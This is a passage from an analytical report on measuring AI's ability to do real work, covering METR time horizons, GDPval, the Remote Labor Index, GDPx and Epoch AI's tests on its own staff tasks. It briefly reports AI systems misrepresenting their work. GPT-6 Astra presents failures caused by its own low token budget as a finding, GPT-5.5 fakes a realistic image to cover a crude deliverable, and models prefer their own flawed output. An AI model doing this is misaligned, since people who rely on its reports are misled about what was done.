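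Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to check how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and those that took 30, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal improvements in what a model can do.

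Many of the human times are also rough. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the task set, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) that if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

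A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. In March 2026 a correction to the statistics reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). Errors of this size matter little when horizons have grown many times over, but they make a single model's horizon a poor basis for deciding which jobs the model can do.

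### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a test, and gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. For example, a task got a point if mistakes were irreversible, the environment changed while the agent was working, the agent had to coordinate with others in real time, or nobody had spelled out how the result would be judged.

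Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. But models improved at similar rates on the tidier and messier halves of the tasks.

This fits the idea of a constant messiness tax, but the rated tasks were all at the tidy end of the scale. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tax could be constant up to 8 and still increase above it, where much professional work probably falls. The models also all predate mid-2025.

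Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the tax is large and growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam puts the 80% horizon on this internal work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The horizons Naam derives from benchmarks for the same models are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, which would rule out a constant tax.

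For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam inferred the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks, rather than using horizons measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have completed, for example because a necessary file was inaccessible. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that makes the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, the horizon would fall to zero.

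Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to the essay. Such tasks would explain part of the gap without any weakness in the model, but the internal figures are still relevant because real work includes requests that nobody can fulfil as written, and a good employee notices this and asks. The exact ratios are doubtful, but the direction agrees with OpenAI's own account. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

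### Harder tasks and matters of judgment

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In May it warned on its website that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's response, a harder set of tasks with checkable answers and some open-ended ones that need human graders. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the checkable tasks, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

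Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days. Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week. Both figures can be right, since a model will complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. But most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates, so the 27-hour figure is less certain than METR's earlier figures for shorter tasks.

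These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models do well only on small exercises. A programming job that takes several days requires an agent to plan, find its own mistakes and keep track of what it has tried. The checkable tasks still don't test whether a model can decide what is worth doing or judge whether the result is good, which is a large part of what senior staff are paid for.

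METR tested this kind of judgment by having models design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then graded. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. That may be a little harsher than METR's own grades, because METR rated designs by the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

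METR had seen a similar weakness in June, in pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. But according to METR (2026), it made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can grade. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good, so developers have much less to train models on.

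Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed to understand what models can do. The results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that easily measured tasks rarely resemble professional practice. They fit less well with any suggestion that judgment is out of AI's reach, because the evaluation designs had improved so much in a year.

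It is much harder to estimate how soon models will be good enough at such work. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and grades such as "borderline" provide no units for measuring progress. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

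## Tests built from paid jobs: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's tasks come mostly from software, and only a few need human graders. In autumn 2025 two other groups released tests that cover a much wider range of paid work and rely on people to judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents projects that freelancers have already completed, and people judge whether a client would accept the result.

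When the tests came out, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the professional in 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Forecasters could have used GDPval to argue that AI was about to transform office work, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it could do almost none of it.

### How OpenAI chose its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it takes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counts as digital if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which range from film editors to compliance officers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

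Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Reviewers checked each task an average of five times to make sure that it was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could do it. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published scores come from a subset of 220, which take a professional just under seven hours each on average.

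This method covers the economy far more evenly than most benchmarks do. But GDPval leaves out physical work and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or talking to other people. Those exclusions affect every occupation on the list, so even a model with a perfect score would have been tested on only part of each job.

### What a win means

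In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a potential customer. The files include the customer's request and a price list, and the quote has to meet World Health Organization standards that the worker must look up. The model and a human professional each produce a spreadsheet. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the files and the two unlabelled spreadsheets, and decides which spreadsheet is better or calls a tie. Each comparison usually takes the grader more than an hour.

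OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result, for nine verdicts per task. If four verdicts favored the model's quote, four favored the professional's and one was a tie, the model would score 44% on wins, or 56% on wins and ties. Neither figure measures whether the quote was good enough to send.

Graders could sometimes guess which quote came from a model, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Personal taste also affected the grades, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

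Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best when GDPval launched, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Because OpenAI sells competing models, this result is some evidence that its test did not favour them. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while the other leading models lost most often because they did not follow instructions.

Many of the GPT-5 outputs that lost a comparison were still usable. When other experts examined them, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including 3% as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. They judged another 23% to be better than the professional's work after all, and most of the rest to be acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use.

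Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how long a task would take if a professional tried the model first and redid the work whenever the result fell short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves (H), and reviewing the model's output took an average of 109 minutes (R). GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, so its working time (M) was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate (w) of 39%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%.

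Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That is true of the model's working time, but it leaves out the time spent reviewing and repairing the output. Once that time is counted, a model has to win about 28% of the time before it saves the professional any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made the work slower.

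The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes the professional starts again after every loss, although many losing outputs were usable, and it leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

### Parity within months

Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, examines GPT-5.2's score of 70.9%, reached by December 2025, less than three months after the test came out. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Counting ties as successes raises a score, since two equally good workers would both get more than 50%. But GPT-5.2 Pro won more than twice as often as it lost, so it also passed a stricter test of parity.

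With GPT-5's other figures unchanged, a 60% win rate would save a professional 32% of their time on these tasks, or 46% if ties are also good enough to use. That would be a large gain for anyone whose job consisted of such tasks. Some of the improvement may come from hindsight, though. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks require work as of a date that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and models with web access can look up what happened.

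OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test and ranks models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each one. This result does not show that Astra is less capable in general.

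### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that freelancers had already finished. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each project has a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

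The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Both get good publicity from a hard test that stays in use, though neither has an obvious reason to want low scores in particular.

In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wants a new design with a marquise-cut stone. The agent gets a photograph and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. An evaluator compares the agent's files with the brief and the freelancer's version, then chooses one of three ratings:

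1. The work falls short of the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It is acceptable and better than the freelancer's work.

Three evaluators rate each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a much better design for the ring in 2026 than earlier models had. But the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a client would not have accepted the design, so Fable 5 got no more credit for it than an agent that delivered an empty file.

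The best agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each managed 2.1%. Evaluators' written comments gave the following reasons for failure, and some deliverables had more than one:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
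| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by re-examining every success and checking results from 50 random projects, where they found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample that small, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, enough to substantially change a score of 2.5%.

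The launch score also partly reflected a poor set-up. Epoch AI notes that agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. The organisers later extended the limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored about 4%, so the set-up was not the main obstacle.

### Progress by July 2026

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.2%. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

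Some of the increase came from a better setup for the agents. They now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, when necessary, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models, because it costs more to run. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore reflects a difference in budget as well as in ability.

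Cost affects whether anyone would use such an agent. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The actual cost is lower because many attempts don't reach the limit. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the one project in six that was good enough, or know in advance which projects to give the agent.

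The organisers tried using an AI judge to make the test cheaper. They adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human judges' average of about 3%. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, between two and three times the human scores. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the model. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI-graded tests may be good enough to compare models even when they are misleading about how much work a model can do.

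### Why the two scores were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote from experience | Projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
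| Question for the judge | Which is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| GPT-5's launch score | 39% | 1.7% |

GDPval's detailed prompts make its tasks easier than ordinary work. When OpenAI shortened the prompts, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. RLI's tasks are also easier than a job in this way, because they supply all the necessary information, so the detail in GDPval's prompts doesn't explain why scores on the two tests differ.

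The longer projects in RLI seem a more likely cause, and on GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer. But within RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. An agent could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly. METR's time horizons would therefore be a poor guide to this kind of work.

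The two tests also use different standards for judging work, but this does not explain GPT-5's low RLI score either. GDPval's preference vote can be stricter than RLI's acceptance standard, because usable work loses if the professional's is better. At least 80% of GPT-5's GDPval outputs seem to have been usable, so counting usable outputs instead of wins makes the gap between the tests larger. RLI's standard is somewhat stricter than usability, since the work must also meet the brief as well as the freelancer's did, but that could hardly reduce a score from 80% to 1.7% if the tasks were otherwise similar.

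The most plausible main explanation for the difference in results is the kind of output each test requires. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits language models. RLI requires agents to make files in specialised software and check them by eye or ear, and models were much weaker at this. Agents also had to work on Linux, where programs such as Photoshop do not run, so they used free substitutes. Their few successes at launch were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts, which needed little visual checking.

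The organisers left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowered the scores further. They also left out work that involves meeting clients or working in a team, which probably made AI look more capable. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the agents they tested. That may have been true, but a sample that leaves out some of the easiest work can't establish it. For the same reason, 15.8% is not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do.

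RLI's acceptance standard is closer to a buyer's decision than GDPval's comparison with a professional's work. RLI's evaluators, like the maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches, judge whether the work is good enough to use, whereas a model can win on GDPval by beating a professional whose own work was poor. But RLI gives no credit for partial work, so it misses most of the value of an assistant. A designer might save a day by spending an hour fixing Fable 5's ring, and the automation rate would still count the project as a failure.

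### A beaten test and a quiet economy

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued that GDPval had failed as a leading indicator of automation. GDPval was perhaps the most careful attempt yet to build a benchmark out of real jobs, and models matched the professionals soon after its release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained modest. The article attributed this gap to the clean, self-contained tasks that benchmarks need.

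Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they note that major technologies often take years or decades to spread. They argue that measures such as adoption and GDP growth therefore lag behind capability, and that a test like GDPval is useful because it gives an earlier warning.

The reply is reasonable about timing, since only a few months had passed between GDPval's release and the objection, far too little for most firms to reorganise. But like the productivity J-curve, it needs a rough date by which the effects should appear. The reply also does not address the second part of the objection, that if GDPval leaves out the hardest parts of a job, its scores would overstate AI's effect even after everyone had adopted AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets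 for its own employees.

Freelance work can help separate the two explanations, because clients hire for one project at a time and can switch to AI without reorganising a firm. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education and ratings also became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful.

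A 7% fall is real but small for work that is so easy to hand over. It suggests that AI's effects have been modest partly because the tools often weren't good enough to replace a freelancer, and not only because reorganisation is slow. However, the data end before the latest models, and some clients may not have tried AI.

AI may also create freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI brings freelancers new work. Larger project budgets also don't show that freelancers as a whole earned more.

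### Newer ways of choosing the work

Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, built APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The file system it uses also contains material about another client and about privacy laws outside Europe. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of required facts.

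These tasks take experts about two hours on average, less than a third as long as GDPval's. Yet in February 2026 the best model scored 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The irrelevant files may be part of the reason, since the agent has to work out which ones matter. But Mercor's reviewers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so a low score doesn't show that ordinary banking or legal work is equally hard for them. Mercor has a commercial reason to publish difficult tests, because developers whose models do badly may want to buy more expert data.

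Agents' Last Exam covers a broad range of occupations. OpenAI's September 2026 product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model it advertises scored 59.3% on this test, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions to its analysis of chips and AI. The paper argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their high price, so its test doesn't try to cover the whole economy. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, biology and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialised data companies helped make the tasks.

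The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out at the start of November 2026. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A customer would face the same filters, so the lower scores are relevant to how useful the models are, but they understate what the models can do.

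GDPx could be the better guide to revenue at the leading AI companies, if SemiAnalysis is right about where the money will come from. It is a poor guide to AI's effect on employment or total output, because it leaves out most of the work people do. Its choice of fields also relies on a forecast of AI's economic impact, so its scores cannot be independent evidence that the forecast is right.

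## Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's tasks

In 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. By November the best model met about four-fifths of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees, but no model completed any whole task to that standard. The researchers think this may help explain why AI's economic effects trail its benchmark scores, since someone still has to find and fix whatever is wrong.

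### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, ran the first test. In the February article for Epoch AI that criticised GDPval, Ho proposed testing models less rigorously than a benchmark does, by choosing tasks that people really do at work, judging the results by eye, and repeating the exercise as models improve. He picked three tasks, mostly from his own work, and spent 30–60 minutes on each trying to get AI to do it. He counted an output as a success only if he would use it in practice.

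The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Visitors can change the model's assumptions and see graphs of the resulting growth. GATE has more than forty parameters, and its simulations can be unstable. Ho gave Claude Code the academic paper, the original site and descriptions of the graphs. It quickly produced a working website, but many of the predictions were very different from the real model's, which someone who didn't know the original might not have noticed.

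For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article that Ho had already written, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. It had the survey data and earlier articles as style examples. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes without evidence. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude added the graphs, but so many small errors remained that he would rather have started from scratch.

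The third task was to publish a finished article by copying it from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, then fixing the tables, images and footnotes. Ho finds this boring and usually needs about two hours. Claude, working through a web browser, had trouble even copying the text and ended up reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but left out some of the footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled draft to more than 10,000 subscribers.

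| Task | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho thought success would be as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

The three chances for 2026 add up to 25%, so Ho's figures imply at least a 75% chance that AI would still fail at all three tasks at the end of the year.

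Ho based the website forecast partly on METR's time horizons. He expected them to reach about a day by December 2026, and guessed that the website would take a person several days. Horizons had passed that mark by November. For publishing, he relied on METR's horizons for visual computer tasks, which are much shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of only 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual ones. At two doublings a year, the visual horizon would reach two hours between early and late 2028, a range that includes Ho's date.

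Models may have improved at this kind of work faster than that. The strategy video game Slay the Spire requires a player to click the right things on the screen for long stretches. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is only indirect evidence about using office software, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

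Ho had no trend to extrapolate for writing, but he expected slower progress because good writing is hard to measure and AI companies can earn more from programming. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Measured as jobs multiplied by pay, the programming market is roughly nine times as large. Yet Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, so the tasks a worker finds hardest are not necessarily the last that AI will learn.

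Even if all three forecasts come true, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029, because the bottleneck would move. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. Ho thinks bottlenecks can shift surprisingly far, and that people often discover the next one only when they reach it. Forecasters who predict when AI will do a job by looking at only one of its tasks will therefore tend to be too early, as Hinton was with radiologists.

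### The Epoch Automation Reports

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the Epoch Automation Reports, a larger version of the exercise. According to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres, and designing research. Each model had about the same information as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

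Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using a rubric (a list of requirements) based on what it expects of employees. The score is the percentage of requirements that the work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

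### Why 65% is a failed task

Some requirements are much harder to meet than others, and the models may have met mostly the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do two-thirds of the job. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Work like this could meet many of the task's requirements, with sound code and tidy graphs, and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

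Fable 5.1 made a less dangerous but equally revealing mistake in a design task. It had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put too much information in a chart for the chart to communicate anything effectively. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Deleting the excess information would be quick, but someone would first have to decide what the chart was for, which is a large part of a designer's work.

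Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them. That is a demanding standard, because colleagues revise people's work too. Ho usually gets lots of comments on his drafts, whereas the models got none. An employee's first draft might not score 100% either, just as METR's maintainers turned down some of the human-written patches.

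Epoch AI removed one basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task is reasonable in a test of what models still can't do, but it means that a result of "no tasks passed" partly reflects the choice of tasks.

### When a better draft starts to save time

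Hong and colleagues suggest that these failures may explain why AI has had limited economic impact so far. In their view, people keep doing a task themselves until AI's work is good enough to use, and then hand it over. Steady improvement in models could therefore suddenly change how people work.

As an invented example, suppose an employee takes ten hours to write a report that has to meet 20 requirements. Checking an AI's draft takes three hours, and fixing each unmet requirement takes another hour. The employee will use the draft only if checking and fixing it takes less than ten hours.

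| Requirements met on average | Hours to check and fix | Hours saved | Chance of a faultless draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 0 | Under 0.01% |
| 65% | 10 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 7 | 3 | 1% |
| 95% | 4 | 6 | 36% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 6.8 | 82% |

Progress up to 65% saves no time. Above that, every five percentage points saves an hour. To save the last three hours, the employee would have to stop checking the drafts. That may be unwise even at 99%, because nearly one draft in five would still contain a fault.

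The last column assumes the requirements are independent, so a model that meets each one with probability p meets all 20 with probability p²⁰. In practice faults tend to occur together, so faultless drafts are more common than this formula implies. They are still rare on AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis (2026) that simulates long office projects with information scattered across thousands of files, such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

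The threshold explanation is too strong if it puts the threshold at 100%. The employee in the example starts saving time well below that level, and Hong and colleagues agree that imperfect work can help. In Epoch AI's July survey of American workers, people used AI for part of a task far more often than for most of it.

The threshold will also differ between tasks and employers, so the total effect across thousands of tasks should grow more gradually, even though each task could change suddenly for the person who does it. Mertens and Thompson (2026) contrast automation that arrives in "crashing waves" with automation that comes as "rising tides".

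The explanation also doesn't account for delays in adoption after AI becomes good enough. Epoch AI could easily start using AI-made charts because its staff already work with AI and a bad chart harms nobody. A hospital would still have to deal with liability, regulation and old computer systems.

### The November round

In November Hong reported results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

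Two models can reach similar ECI scores by doing well on different benchmarks. Lee breaks down the scores of the tested models' predecessors in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Advanced mathematics is of little use for staff tasks such as designing a graphic or building a data tool.

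OpenAI's newer model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October, while Anthropic's average rose by 17 points. Yet both companies had improved on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. In October, Fable 5.1 scored 166 and GPT-6 Astra 169. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Fable 5.2, so it must have gained several points too. If the two rounds of tasks were equally difficult, OpenAI's gains on benchmarks did not carry over to Epoch AI's work.

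Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. No model met the employee standard on any task, so the contractor's work presumably fell short of it too. If Epoch AI is willing to pay for work of that quality, AI can already do some commercially valuable work despite failing the test.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias makes the threshold harder to reach, because the obvious way to reduce the work of checking is to have AI do it, and a model that prefers its own flawed report is a poor judge of whether the report is ready. The bias is also a good reason for Epoch AI to keep grading by hand, especially as an AI judge had greatly overrated agents' work on the Remote Labor Index.

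The results so far are consistent with Ho's low expectations for 2026. In November, no model could produce data tools or short research reports to the required standard, and these resemble his first two tasks. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and Ho had allowed two rounds of comments on the article.

### How far the results apply

Eleven tasks is a very small sample. If they all count equally, each is worth about nine points of a model's average, so two tasks that one model did perfectly and another failed completely would create an 18-point gap. Luck also affects the scores, because each model attempted each task only once. The 17-point difference between the leading models could therefore be much smaller or larger on a different set of tasks.

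The graders know Epoch AI's house style, so they are the right people to decide whether Epoch AI could use the work. However, they may mark down a chart that another employer would publish, and they may be able to tell a colleague's work from a model's. They also have a personal stake, because they are grading models that could replace them. But a general bias against AI would lower every model's score, so it would not explain why one model did so much better than another.

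GDPx ranks the two models in the opposite order, although Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. That weakness may have hurt its performance more in Epoch AI's test, where some tasks involve building software.

The largest gap in the evidence is that all the tasks come from one research organisation. Its staff work mainly with text, data and code, which suits language models, and jobs that involve customers or equipment might be harder to automate. But Epoch AI's research requires originality that much routine office work does not, so models might meet other employers' standards sooner. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover many more kinds of work, but they give the model all the information it needs for each task instead of requiring it to find that information itself.

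As a remedy, Ho suggests that people in many other fields exposed to AI try the same exercise on their own jobs. Their results would be hard to compare because their standards would differ and some would be better at getting good work out of a model. But the results would still show which tasks people in each field were ready to hand over, which is hard to infer from shared benchmark scores.

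## Growth forecasts: how capability is turned into output

GATE, the economic model whose website Ho asked Claude to rebuild, projects 23% economic growth in 2027 on its default settings. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Both methods treat the economy as a collection of tasks and estimate what share of them AI can do. They differ on how much cheaper those tasks become, how much the remaining tasks limit output, and what happens to the proceeds.

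### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in a journal in 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, the gain in total factor productivity is the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI made a tenth of all work 20% cheaper, for example, the economy could produce the same output with about 2% fewer inputs. Acemoglu also explains the theorem in an article for Project Syndicate.

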